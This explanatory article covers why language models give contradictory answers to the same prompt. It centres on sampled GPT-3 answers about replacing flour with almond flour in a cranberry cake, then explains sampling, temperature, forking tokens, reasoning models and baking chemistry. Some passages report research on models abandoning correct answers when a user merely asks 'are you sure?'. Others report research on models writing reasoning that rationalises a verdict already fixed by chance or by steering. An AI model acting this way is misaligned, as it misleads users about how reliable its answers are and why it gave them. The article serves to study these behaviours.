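# Contradictory answers from one prompt: repeated sampling of language models on cooking questions

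## The almond flour question and its four answers

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, can give opposite answers when asked the same question again, even if the user adds no arguments or new facts. This can happen because the software usually picks the words of each answer partly at random. Cooking questions show the effect well because many have yes-or-no answers, and a cook who follows the answer soon finds out whether it was good.

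One published case started in the comments under a recipe for *Almond Cranberry Cake* on the baking blog Celebrating Sweets. A reader who had just made the cake asked whether almond flour would work instead of all-purpose flour, and whether the cake would then still need its almond extract. The extract might be unnecessary because almond flour is made of ground almonds, which could flavor the cake on their own.

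The swap would have changed most of the cake. Mattina's (2025) original version of the recipe, *Almond Cranberry Cake*, uses 1½ cups of all-purpose flour in the batter and 3 tablespoons in the topping. It also uses 1¼ teaspoons of almond extract in the batter, ⅛ teaspoon in the topping and a drop in the icing.

Mattina, who writes the blog, answered no, because the cake needs the structure that all-purpose flour gives it and almond flour is just ground almonds. She said a baker avoiding gluten could try a gluten-free blend that replaces wheat flour cup for cup. She did not address the extract. Another reader reported that one cup of all-purpose flour and "half of almond flour" had worked. If that means half a cup, the reader kept two thirds of the wheat flour, a much smaller substitution than the one in the question.

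Haduong, Gao and Smith (2023), in *Risks and NLP Design*, put the recipe and the reader's question to GPT-3 text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of 2022, as one of sixty such questions that they ran ten times each. They printed four of the answers about the cake, which come to this:

| Does the swap work? | What to do with the almond extract | How to adjust the batter |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1: no, but gluten-free all-purpose flour would | Keep it, but only a drop | No advice |
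| Answer 2: yes, it should be fine | Add a bit more | Add about ¼ cup more almond flour, for its different absorbency |
| Answer 3: yes | Perhaps leave it out, though it would taste good | No advice |
| Answer 4: yes, it should work well | Keep it, for the flavour | Perhaps add a little extra milk |

An answer's verdict is its yes or no, apart from its wording and any extra advice. Answer 1 has the same verdict as Mattina's reply and also suggests a gluten-free blend, as she does. The other three have the opposite verdict. Researchers call her reply the reference answer, meaning the human answer against which they compare the model's. It is one baker's judgement rather than the result of a test bake, but she did write the recipe. The three-to-one split is only a count of the answers the authors chose to print, so it doesn't estimate how often the model would answer no.

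The three yes answers are not consistent with one another either. The extra quarter cup of flour in answer 2 would thicken a wet batter, which makes sense if almond flour absorbs less liquid than wheat flour. The milk in answer 4 would loosen a stiff batter, which makes sense if almond flour absorbs more. Haduong and colleagues point out this contradiction about absorbency. Answers 2 and 4 cannot both be right about the same almond flour, but a simple count of yeses and noes would treat them as agreeing.

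All four answers give different advice on the extract, from a single drop to more than the recipe's 1¼ teaspoons. A mistake with the extract matters less than one with the flour, because it would only take away some flavour rather than possibly ruin the cake.

Each answer reads well on its own, which makes the case awkward for an ordinary user. Answer 2 opens with "I've never made this with almond flour", which is true of a computer program but sounds like a careful home baker. All four answers contain an "I think" or an "I don't think", so the hedging doesn't help the user decide which one to trust. A user who asks once also sees only one answer. She might buy a gluten-free blend after reading answer 1, or buy almond flour and add milk after reading answer 4, without learning that the other answer was possible.

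### How a language model writes an answer

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The prediction is a list of probabilities. In the book's example, a toy model with a four-word vocabulary is given the phrase "So long and thanks for" and assigns "all" a probability of 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. A real model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and does the same over a very large vocabulary of them.

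To turn probabilities into text, the software chooses one token, adds it to the end of the existing text, and runs the model again on the result. It repeats this until the model produces a special token that marks the end. Each new token depends on all the earlier ones, and the model has no finished answer stored in advance.

The prompt is the text at the start of this process. For the cake, Haduong and colleagues built the prompt from the ingredients, the instructions, the reader's question and the word "Answer:", and the model continued from there. In a chatbot, the prompt is usually longer than what the user typed, because the company silently adds its own instructions in front. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, these ran to 1,700 words, according to Jurafsky and Martin. They count as part of the prompt because the probabilities depend on them too. Two people who type the same question into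 different apps may therefore be giving different prompts.

The model supplies the probabilities, but something still has to do the choosing. The simplest rule is to take the most probable token every time, which goes by the name of greedy decoding. After "So long and thanks for" it always produces "all". With the same model and the same prompt, greedy decoding gives exactly the same text on every run, at least in principle. (Services that run models over the internet do not always manage this. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, cite several studies in which repeated greedy requests came back different.)

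But greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive, so the most common method is sampling. The software draws the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. In the toy example, it would pick "all" a little under half the time and "the" about a third. A setting called temperature flattens or sharpens the probabilities before each draw.

One complete answer produced this way is called a sampled answer. Haduong and colleagues call it a "decoding", which can confuse newcomers because the textbook uses that word for the procedure of choosing tokens, not the resulting text.

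None of the four cake answers comes from a malfunction, because the researchers used sampling, which is supposed to produce different texts. Greedy decoding should have produced the same answer all ten times, which would have hidden the disagreement without settling the question. We can't tell from the four printed answers which verdict that single answer would have had.

### What counts as a contradiction between samples

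Two sampled answers contradict each other when they come from the same model and the same prompt and cannot both be right, as with a yes and a no about almond flour. Haduong and colleagues use a wider term, output instability, for inconsistent or opposing answers to one prompt. They include answers that name different substitute ingredients, which need not conflict. For example, the current version of the cranberry cake allows either butter or oil, so if one answer recommended butter and another recommended oil, the difference would be harmless because neither would be wrong.

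Newer models still vary from run to run. Bagal and colleagues repeatedly gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,000 customer comments and the same three questions, then compared the lists of themes it returned. On a scale from 0 (two lists match completely) to 1 (they share nothing), the average was 0.765. (Two lists of five themes with one theme in common would score 0.8.) Lists can differ without contradicting each other, so this is evidence of variation but not of opposite verdicts. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) reports a case closer to the almond flour question, in which Claude Sonnet 4 switched between option A and option B on almost every sample of one question about being disconnected. That question was chosen because it was among the most variable in the set, so the result shows that such switching can happen but not that it is usual.

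A user of a commercial service cannot assume that repeated prompts go to the same model. *Ask Again* (2026) collected repeated answers to the same queries from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in 1,200 batches, and in 101 of them the label for the underlying model changed partway through. But gradual change in the services explains very little of the variation between answers. Within a batch, which typically took a few minutes, the time between two answers had practically no relation to how similar they were.

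Researchers use the word "inconsistency" for several other things as well. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, reviewed the literature from 2019 to 2025 and found no commonly agreed definition; some of the definitions in use contradict one another. Contradiction between samples, the subject of what follows, is easy to confuse with three related phenomena.

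A single answer can contradict itself, for example by recommending almond flour in its first sentence and then warning that the cake will collapse without wheat flour. Haduong and colleagues list self-contradiction as a separate type of error. An attentive reader can catch it because both statements are in the same answer. None of the four cake answers contradicts itself, and someone who reads only answer 4 can't tell from it what answer 1 said.

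A model may also change its answer when somebody rewords the question. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested a range of models on paraphrases of test questions, and on average 15% to 30% of the questions drew more than one answer. Rewording changes the prompt, so the model's probabilities may change too. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) also measures changes across paraphrases, although its title could suggest repeated sampling of one prompt.

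When a question is reworded and the answers are also sampled, the variation in the answers reflects both the rewording and the random draws. There are two ways to separate these effects. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) uses greedy decoding on every paraphrase, which removes the random draws. *Compared to What?* (2026) keeps the sampling but first repeats the unchanged prompt to measure how much the answers vary without rewording, and counts a rewording as having an effect only if it produces more variation than that.

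The second precaution can considerably change how a result is interpreted. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) tested whether changing the worked examples in a prompt affected models' judgments of whether a portrait was real or computer-made. For GPT-5.5, it measured 11.4% variation with varied examples and 9.1% with an identical prompt, so most of the apparent sensitivity to the examples was the model's ordinary variation between runs.

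The last related case is a model changing its answer after the user objects. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models changed 46% of their answers when asked only "are you sure?", averaged over ten models and seven tasks. Researchers call this tendency to give way sycophancy. The prompt has changed here too, since it now includes the model's first answer and the user's doubt.

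Such a change can also be for the better. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes between a model that drops a correct answer under pressure that contains no new information and one that corrects a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. If a user replies to answer 4 that wheat flour holds the cake together, the model is right to switch to no, because the user has given a reason and not just asked "Are you sure?"

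If a cook replies "are you sure?" to answer 2 and the model changes its answer to no, she can't tell whether her doubt caused the change or the model would have said no anyway when sampled again. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) separate these two explanations by rerunning every exchange without the user's objection, across eleven models and about 760,000 replays. The objections had several times more effect on questions where a model was already close to evenly split between its two possible answers.

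## How sampling turns one prompt into opposite answers

When a model is nearly evenly split between yes and no, random sampling alone can reverse its answer, even if no one objects. Once the model samples a word that gives the verdict, the rest of the answer usually agrees with it.

### From scores to a random draw

At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the score is higher the better the token fits the text so far. The software converts these scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax, which is where the temperature comes in:

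pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, pᵢ is its probability and T is the temperature. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. The probabilities depend only on the temperature and the differences between scores. A temperature of 1 leaves the scores unchanged. A lower temperature widens the differences and makes the highest-scoring token more likely, while a higher one narrows them. The formula is undefined at temperature 0 because it would divide by zero, so software treats that setting as greedy decoding.

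Suppose, as an invented example, that an answer about the almond flour must begin with "Yes" or "No", and that their probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.70 and 0.30. "Yes" is then 2.33 times as probable as "No", so the gap between their scores is 0.847, because exp(0.847) is 2.33. At temperature 0.7, the gap grows to 1.21 and the ratio to 3.35, so the probability of "Yes" is 3.35/4.35, or 0.77. At temperature 0.2, the gap is 4.24, the ratio is about 69, and the probability of "Yes" is 0.986.

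| Temperature | Probability of "Yes" | Probability of "No" | "No" answers expected in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 362 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 300 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 230 |
| 0.2 | 0.986 | 0.014 | 14 |

The model and its scores are the same in every row. At temperature 0.2, someone who asks once will almost certainly get a yes, but if a thousand cooks ask, about fourteen of them will get a no.

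Many services also remove improbable tokens before drawing one. In top-p truncation, the software ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales those probabilities to add up to 1. With p set to 0.95, both openings stay on the list at temperature 1, because "Yes" alone reaches only 0.70. At temperature 0.2, "Yes" alone has 0.986, so the software drops "No" (assuming it applies the temperature first, as software usually does). The last fourteen cooks now get a yes as well, although the model's score for "No" hasn't changed.

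Once the software has drawn "No", the rest of the answer depends on that word too. The model learned from human writing, in which people who open with "No" usually explain why not, so words about structure and crumbling become more probable and encouragement less probable. After "Yes", the probable continuations are reassurance and small adjustments, such as the extra almond flour and the milk in the cake answers. Most continuations fit their opening, but a later token can still reverse the answer, which is one way an answer comes to contradict itself.

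So the reasons in such an answer are poor evidence of how the verdict came about. In the invented case, a random draw produced the verdict before the model wrote any reasons, and the same model would have written equally fluent reasons for the opposite verdict.

Real answers often don't begin with yes or no. Answer 2 about the cake opened with a disclaimer, and the conclusion of an answer that starts with "I" may depend on whether the next word is "think" or "don't". To find where a particular answer could have gone the other way, researchers have to regenerate the rest of it from many points.

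### Single tokens that change the final answer

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2025), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, studied how changing one token affects the answers of GPT-3.5, a now obsolete OpenAI model. They started from one complete answer to each question, such as the one that greedy decoding produces. For every token in it, they listed up to ten alternatives with a probability of at least 5%. They substituted each alternative and let the model finish the answer 30 times. A second model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, extracted the final answer from each completion.

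Weighting the completions by their probabilities gives the likelihood of each final answer at that point in the text. This likelihood usually changes little from one token to the next. If it jumps at a token, the researchers call that a forking token. They used a statistical test for abrupt changes to separate the jumps from slow drift. The procedure used about a million tokens per question, so they tested only about 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

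The share of questions with at least one such jump depended heavily on the task. It was 63% when the model had to join the last letters of four names, 43% on exam questions from many subjects, 32% on trivia that requires combining several facts, and 30% and 27% on two sets of mathematical word problems. It was only 7% on short stories with a choice of two endings, and zero on a simple puzzle about coin flips. In most of the answers without a jump, the model stayed confident in one outcome from beginning to end.

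In one trivia question, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972, and its most likely final answer jumped partway through the response. Up to the 34th token, that answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. At that token, the greedy answer continued with "Mia" instead of "Robin", and the completions from there converged on Mia Sara, who was born on June 19 of a different year. The model's estimated confidence was about 40% at the first token and about 100% at the last, so checking only the final confidence would not reveal that another answer had been likely.

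The token that decides a verdict need not be "yes" or "no", or even have any bearing on the question. In one math problem, the fork came after the words "weekly consumption", where the next token could be an opening parenthesis or the word "by". With the parenthesis, the most likely final answer was $3,528, and with "by" it was $504. Both were wrong, as the correct answer was 21.

Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance of finishing an answer without drawing any token that would greatly shift the likely outcome. On a yes-or-no question, their threshold for such a shift works out at about 42 percentage points. The average chance ranged from 13% on the exam questions to 33% on one of the mathematical sets. It was only 20% on the coin-flip puzzle, even though the original answers had no jumps, because other tokens that could have been drawn would have shifted the outcome. A draw can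 greatly shift the odds without changing the final answer, so this doesn't mean that 80% of samples would end differently.

The researchers compare this with human speech. Someone who says "hole" by mistake when telling a story about a hotel probably won't change the story to fit, but a language model might. The researchers suggest that people usually plan what they mean to some degree before they speak, while a model without any hidden reasoning settles on a meaning as it writes.

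### Models that reason before they answer

Many newer models, called reasoning models, do have such a stage. They write a long chain of reasoning before the final answer, so the verdict no longer has to depend on the first word the user sees. Services often hide or shorten this reasoning. The tests so far suggest that reasoning moves the branching point to an earlier, often hidden part of the text rather than removing it.

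In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) took a reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and reran it from each sentence of its reasoning, 100 times per sentence. The reasoning texts averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step changed the final answer more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. The calculations were necessary, but an earlier choice of plan had often made them predictable. The experiment used ten mathematics questions, chosen because the model solved them between 25% and 75% of the time, so it shows where in the reasoning answers diverge but not how often they do.

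*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) charts in detail a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's work on one competition problem. The researchers restarted the model 16 times from each of 128 line breaks. At eight places, the chance of a correct final answer changed by at least 25 percentage points. In one long stretch, every restart led to the correct answer, but the model's uncertainty about the next token was often high because several wordings would do equally well. When the researchers used that uncertainty to choose ten places, six fell in this stretch. High uncertainty about the next token is therefore a poor sign that the final answer is undecided.

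*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the original forking study, tested two models with eight billion parameters each on 100 exam questions. One was an ordinary model made to reason step by step, and the other was a true reasoning model. With only 20 restarts per point, the likely outcome seems to change constantly. Hundreds of restarts show that most of these changes are sampling noise around a smooth curve with a few sharp forks. The forks in the first study were therefore not peculiar to GPT-3.5, though the small movements between them deserve little attention. The evidence is limited to small models and multiple-choice questions. According to the paper, an AI agent carried out the research and wrote the first draft under human direction.

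Reasoning models seem to settle on an answer earlier when the question is easier. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small classifiers to predict the final answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, from their internal activity partway through the reasoning. They also interrupted the models and made them answer immediately. On exam questions that mostly require recall, both methods could often identify the final answer almost from the start, long before the written reasoning revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, both methods started near chance and improved as the reasoning went on. Smaller models related to DeepSeek-R1 settled later even on the easier questions.

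The almond flour question is probably closer to the recall questions, since it depends on a few facts about flour. If so, a large model may write much of its reasoning after its answer is practically fixed, and that reasoning would be unlikely to change the answer.

Other tests found less early commitment. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), fewer than 4% of the answers that ended up correct were already available after the first step of reasoning. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports a failed attempt to find Boppana and colleagues' early answers in a model with seven billion parameters. It doesn't treat this as contradicting their result, because its model was smaller and its method of reading the model's activity was weaker.

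*Why2Speak* (2026) has perhaps the most useful comparison, because it covers the same kind of decision, whether to intervene in a situation, with and without reasoning. Without reasoning, a classifier could read the decision almost perfectly from the model's activity at the end of the prompt, scoring 0.997 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With reasoning, the decision was hard to read for most of the chain and became clear only near its end, where the score reached 0.976. In this task, at least, reasoning moved the decision from before the first written word to the end of a long text, after many random draws.

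Reasoning also gives the model a chance to recover from an unlucky draw. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that reasoning models often bring back an important idea after researchers remove the sentence that contained it, so changing one sentence need not change the outcome. But recovery is unreliable. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), a wrong first step substantially reduced final accuracy. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026), full reasoning often led to the same wrong answer that the model gave when it answered at once. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that even starting the reasoning with "Let" or "To" led to different structure, length and accuracy on the same questions.

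A model that reasons before answering can still argue for whatever came first. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied models deciding whether to call an external tool, and could read the decision from the models' activity before the reasoning began. Altering that activity to push the decision the other way changed the behavior in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the models' reasoning often justified the new decision instead of resisting it. The effect on the text resembles what happens after a "Yes" or a "No", although the researchers changed the decision deliberately rather than by random sampling.

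### How often ten answers agree

Researchers can measure how often sampling changes a model's answer by asking many questions repeatedly. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked each model a set of four-option exam questions ten times at each of three temperatures. They counted a question as consistently answered if the model chose the same option at least nine times out of ten, whether or not it was correct.

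This rule is strict. With a 0.70 probability of "Yes", the invented flour question would pass in only about 15% of ten-answer trials. It would pass in 29% at temperature 0.7 and in 99% at temperature 0.2, so a model with the same underlying probabilities would look inconsistent at one setting and almost perfectly consistent at another.

The small models in the study, which have two to eight billion parameters, behaved in much this way:

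| Temperature | Questions answered consistently, average of small models | Range of the three medium-sized models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 69% | 96–99% |
| 0.7 | 46% | 91–98% |
| 1.0 | 32% | 87–98% |

Pinhanez and colleagues present these averages as covering nine small models, but the averages match their detailed results only if one leaves out the least consistent model, which they elsewhere set aside as an outlier. With that model included, the averages would be 64%, 41% and 29%. Two other models, one four times the size of the other, have identical results in every column, which looks like a copying error. Neither problem changes the pattern. A second set of questions, from a medical licensing exam, gave similar averages of 64%, 42% and 35%.

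Consistency also varied widely between models of the same size, which the averages don't show. At temperature 1.0, the basic version of Llama 3 with eight billion parameters answered 11% of the questions consistently, while the version that Meta had further trained to follow instructions answered 50% consistently.

A model's overall score doesn't show how often its answers contradict each other. At temperature 0.3, the basic Llama 3 averaged 59% correct across the ten runs, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point, but it answered only 53% of the questions consistently. Its score stayed almost the same because about as many answers changed from right to wrong between runs as from wrong to right.

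The medium-sized models, with roughly 50 to 80 billion parameters, were far steadier. Temperature 1 does not sharpen the probabilities, so these models must have given one letter nearly all of the probability on most questions. But Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion parameters, still fell from 96% at temperature 0.3 to 87% at 1.0. The authors also warn that larger models may have seen more of the exam questions in training, which could make them look more consistent than they would be on new ones.

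These figures also don't carry over directly to a chatbot's advice about a cake. The researchers prompted the model to give the letter first and an explanation afterwards, and in most runs they stopped it after three tokens, so they were measuring something very close to the single draw between "Yes" and "No". A longer answer has more points where samples can diverge, and free text can differ in more ways than a letter can. In the test by Bagal and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 gave changing lists of themes, which shows that a much newer model can still vary a great deal when its answers are open-ended.

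### Different answers at temperature 0

Repeated requests don't always return the same text even at temperature 0, which should remove this variation. Atil and colleagues call this the non-determinism of "deterministic" settings in their 2025 work on commercial models, which Pinhanez and colleagues cite.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives the best explanation. It starts with the fact that computers keep only a limited number of digits, so they round after each addition, and the result can depend on the order. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A model computes its scores with an enormous number of additions, and a different order can change the scores slightly.

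According to Thinking Machines Lab, the order of the additions varies because a server saves time by processing several users' requests together, and its software divides up the additions differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. The rounding in one user's answer therefore depends on how busy the service is at that moment, which the user can't see or control. Many engineers had assumed that the order varies because the processors in a graphics chip work in parallel and finish at unpredictable times. But the lab says the operations that normally produce a model's scores use a fixed order for a given batch, so the same batch gives exactly the same result every time.

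To measure the effect, the company asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, because Queens is part of New York City. The experiment shows that the text can vary at temperature 0, but it contains no example of a reversed verdict.

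Rounding could directly reverse an answer only if the two leading tokens were almost tied. With "Yes" at 0.70 and "No" at 0.30, a tiny change in the scores doesn't affect which comes first. An indirect reversal is easier to imagine. Rounding could tip a near-tie between two harmless wordings, and the new wording could lead to a fork later on, like the parenthesis in the mathematical problem.

Engineers can remove this source of variation. When Thinking Machines Lab used arithmetic routines that add in the same order whatever the size of the batch, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. These routines are slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with an improved version of them, compared with 26 seconds normally. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program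 for running language models on servers, built on the method. Yuan et al. (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reduce the rounding by storing the model's numbers in 16 bits but calculating in 32.

Getting the same answer every time doesn't show how close the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" are. In the invented example, greedy decoding always writes "Yes", and it would do so whether "Yes" had a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. Repeatability also doesn't show whether answers at low temperature are more often correct.

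Greedy decoding doesn't reliably give the verdict that sampling would produce most often. Suppose an answer begins with "Yes" with probability 0.40, "No" with 0.35 and "I" with 0.25, and four out of five answers beginning with "I" advise against the swap. Sampling at temperature 1 then produces a no 55% of the time (0.35 plus four fifths of 0.25), but greedy decoding starts with "Yes". Something similar happened with the two actresses. Robin Tunney was the most likely final answer at the beginning of the text, but greedy decoding arrived at Mia Sara. Barring rounding differences, repeating that question at temperature 0 would give the wrong actress every time.

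## Why models are divided about ingredient substitutions

A model might give both "yes" and "no" a real chance when asked about substituting almond flour, because the swap works in some circumstances and fails in others.

### What each flour does in a cake

Davidson (2014), in *Cake-Making*, explains that tiny air bubbles trapped in cake batter expand in the oven and lift the batter, and then protein and starch set and hold the cake up. The protein comes from eggs and from gluten, a stretchy network that forms when wheat flour gets wet. Starch makes up most of the flour, and its granules absorb water and swell when they are hot enough, which bakers call gelatinization. Mizukoshi, Kawada and Matsui (1979), in *Model Studies of Cake Baking*, found that starch in sponge cake batter gelatinized between 79 and 88 °C and egg protein set between 82 and 96 °C, so the two build the structure at almost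 the same time.

Almond flour's lack of gluten can't fully explain why the swap fails, although it is the usual explanation, because cakes can be made without gluten. Sahagún, Bravo and colleagues, in *Influence of protein source on the characteristics of gluten-free layer cakes*, made cakes from rice flour with added protein. The American flour company King Arthur Baking told a customer in 2017 that its gluten-free blend could replace all-purpose flour cup for cup, but that almond flour doesn't work well as a full substitute. Rice flour and most gluten-free blends still contain plenty of starch, which Figoni (2003), in *Starches Gelatinize*, calls "often the forgotten structure builder in flour".

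A quarter cup of almond flour contains 5 grams of carbohydrate, compared with 23 grams for wheat flour, according to the low-carb baking blog All Day I Dream About Food. For the 1½ cups in the cranberry cake's batter, that comes to about 30 grams instead of 138. Almond flour also has much more fat, which makes a cake moist and tender but doesn't hold it up.

The swap also affects how wet the batter is. In King Arthur Baking's *Baking with Almond Flour* (2017), a test baker replaced a quarter of the flour in scones and biscuits without changing the liquid, and both doughs became softer and stickier. Almond flour has less starch than wheat flour and no gluten, so it binds less water. It is also lighter, at 3⅜ ounces per cup compared with 4¼ for all-purpose flour, so a cup-for-cup swap uses about a fifth less flour by weight.

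Of the two opposite adjustments in the model's answers about the cake, adding a quarter cup of almond flour is more sensible, since it would make up nearly two thirds of the missing weight. Extra milk would thin a batter that is probably too soft already. The evidence is indirect, because the tests used doughs in which most of the flour was still wheat. A baker who packs too much almond flour into the cup could well need the milk, however. In a 2022 reply to a reader, King Arthur Baking suggested that dry results with almond flour might come from the way she measured it. Neither adjustment replaces the lost starch and gluten, so neither is likely to save a cake that depends on them.

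How much flour the baker replaces matters more than either adjustment. For cakes, cookies and other baking without yeast, King Arthur Baking recommends replacing a quarter of the flour. For yeast dough, the company recommends keeping all the wheat flour and adding up to a third of a cup of almond flour per cup. Its test baker compared several recipes with their standard versions:

| Recipe | Almond flour | Result |
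|---|---|---|
| Pancakes | A quarter of the flour | More tender, and rose a tiny bit more |
| Hot milk cake | A quarter of the flour | Slightly moister and more tender, but rose slightly less |
| Biscuits | A quarter of the flour | Spread more, rose less and crumbled when broken in half |
| Chocolate chip cookies | All of the flour | Spread until only ⅛ inch thick; very fragile, but delicious |
| Soft dinner rolls | Added to the usual wheat flour | Rose about as much, and were a bit more tender |

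None of these tests used a cake with almond flour as its only flour. King Arthur Baking advises finding a recipe written for that kind of cake. Such a recipe can rely more on eggs, which set at nearly the same temperatures as starch. A reader's question in the cooking magazine Milk Street's *Nut-Free Substitutes for Almond Flour in Baking* (2020) also suggests that almond flour recipes use more eggs. She was replacing almond flour with wheat flour and had read that she should cut the eggs by up to half.

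The best-supported answer for the cranberry cake is yes if the baker replaces about a quarter of the flour with almond flour, and no if she replaces all of it and changes nothing else. A cake made entirely with almond flour can work with more eggs and other changes, but it is really a different recipe. Another reader reported success replacing about a third of the flour, which is only slightly more than the company recommends.

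### Facts missing from the question

The reader who asked about the cake probably meant to replace all the flour, since she wrote "instead of". But she didn't say so, and she didn't say whether she was willing to add eggs or what would count as working. The all-almond cookies were a success for anyone who cared mainly about taste, but not for anyone who wanted a sturdy cookie. If one sampled answer uses a strict standard and another a lenient one, they can give opposite verdicts even when both describe almond flour the same way.

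Many substitution questions have this problem because an ingredient does different jobs in different dishes. *A Survey on Food Ingredient Substitutions* (Kim, Venkataramanan and Sheth, 2025) gives the example of eggs. They bind the other ingredients in a cake, so a vegan replacement must do the same, but tofu may be fine in place of scrambled eggs. A recipe usually shows which job the ingredient does. The cake prompt included the recipe, so the missing facts were mostly about the baker's plans.

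*Self-Consistency of Large Language Models under Ambiguity* (Bartsch, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2023) tested older OpenAI models on questions with several correct answers. It used number sequences because every correct answer could be worked out in advance. For example, 7, 11, 15 can continue with 19 if the rule is to add four each time, or with a second 15 under a less obvious rule that combines the binary digits of two numbers. The prompt listed the permitted types of rule, so the models could in principle notice the ambiguity.

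Researchers used greedy decoding to ask models for the next number in a sequence in one prompt and for the rule in another, then checked whether the two answers were consistent. They were consistent 67% of the time for text-davinci-003, 75% for GPT-3.5 and 82% for GPT-4. The researchers estimate that choosing at random among the valid answers would have produced figures between 9% and 15%. The models therefore strongly tended to choose the same interpretation in separate conversations.

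The researchers could see token probabilities only for text-davinci-003, the model that answered the almond flour question. When it continued a number sequence, it usually ranked the other correct numbers, which fit different interpretations of the sequence, above all the incorrect ones. Bartsch and colleagues warn that results on number sequences may not carry over to ordinary language. The experiment also compared answers to two different prompts instead of repeated answers to the same prompt. Still, it shows that a model can appear to favor only one answer while giving some probability to others that are equally correct.

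Asking the models to list every correct answer helped only partly. They rarely included wrong answers, but they found fewer than half of the correct ones, even with several worked examples in the prompt. A cook who asks a chatbot for "all the ways this could work" may therefore get a mostly correct list that omits the option she needs.

### Conflicting advice in the texts

A model may also be divided because the people who wrote its training text disagreed. Bartsch and colleagues point out that a language model learns to imitate many speakers, including their incompatible beliefs.

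Advice about almond flour conflicts. In Milk Street's *Can Bread Flour Replace All-Purpose Flour in Baking* (2020), a staff member advises against replacing all of the all-purpose flour with almond flour, because it has more fat and no gluten. Fully Healthy's *Can You Substitute Almond Flour for Regular Flour* says that bakers can make the substitution, but that the result will be softer and less structured. All Day I Dream About Food recommends almond flour for low-carb cakes if the baker knows how to work with it. The Milk Street reader who asked about eggs had found sources that swap the two flours one to one and others that use two cups of almond flour for each cup of wheat flour.

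Most of this advice is compatible when its conditions are included. A low-carb blogger who writes her own recipes and a magazine editor who warns against altering someone else's can both be right. A model may contradict itself if it learns that almond flour "works in cakes" and that it "doesn't replace flour" without learning when each is true. Some of the advice is also wrong. Haduong and colleagues found Google results claiming that teff, a dense gluten-free grain, can replace all-purpose flour, and they think it understandable that the model repeated the mistake.

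The texts disagree, which makes them a plausible cause of the model's divided answers. Proving that they are the cause would require tracing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" back to particular texts.

A large dataset built from the same kind of advice shows how the conditions get lost. For *Learning to Substitute Ingredients in Recipes*, Fatemi, Duval and colleagues (2023) gathered readers' comments on the recipes in Recipe1M, a collection of about a million online recipes. They picked out sentences containing "instead", "substitute", "in place of" or "replace", and kept those that named exactly two ingredients, both close to the keyword and only one of them in the recipe. From each sentence they saved only the two ingredients and the link to the recipe, which discarded any conditions the reader had given. The resulting dataset, Recipe1MSubs, has about 70,500 substitutions.

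None of these filters checks how the dish turned out. Under the published rules, a reader's comment that "I used almond flour instead of all-purpose flour and it fell apart" would count as a valid substitution, and so would the question "Can I use almond flour instead of all-purpose flour?" The rules would miss Mattina's reply about the cranberry cake because she wrote "swap", which isn't one of the keywords.

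Even a comment that clearly reports success is weak evidence. The writer usually baked one cake, with no standard version to compare it to. She may have replaced only part of the flour or added an egg without mentioning it, and she may be easier to please than the next baker. People whose cakes failed may be more or less likely to comment, and the dataset doesn't show which. Fatemi and colleagues also observe that people tend to replace ingredients that are rare, expensive, unhealthy or likely to cause allergies. A swap may therefore be common because many people want it. Almond flour, for example, appeals to people avoiding gluten or carbohydrates.

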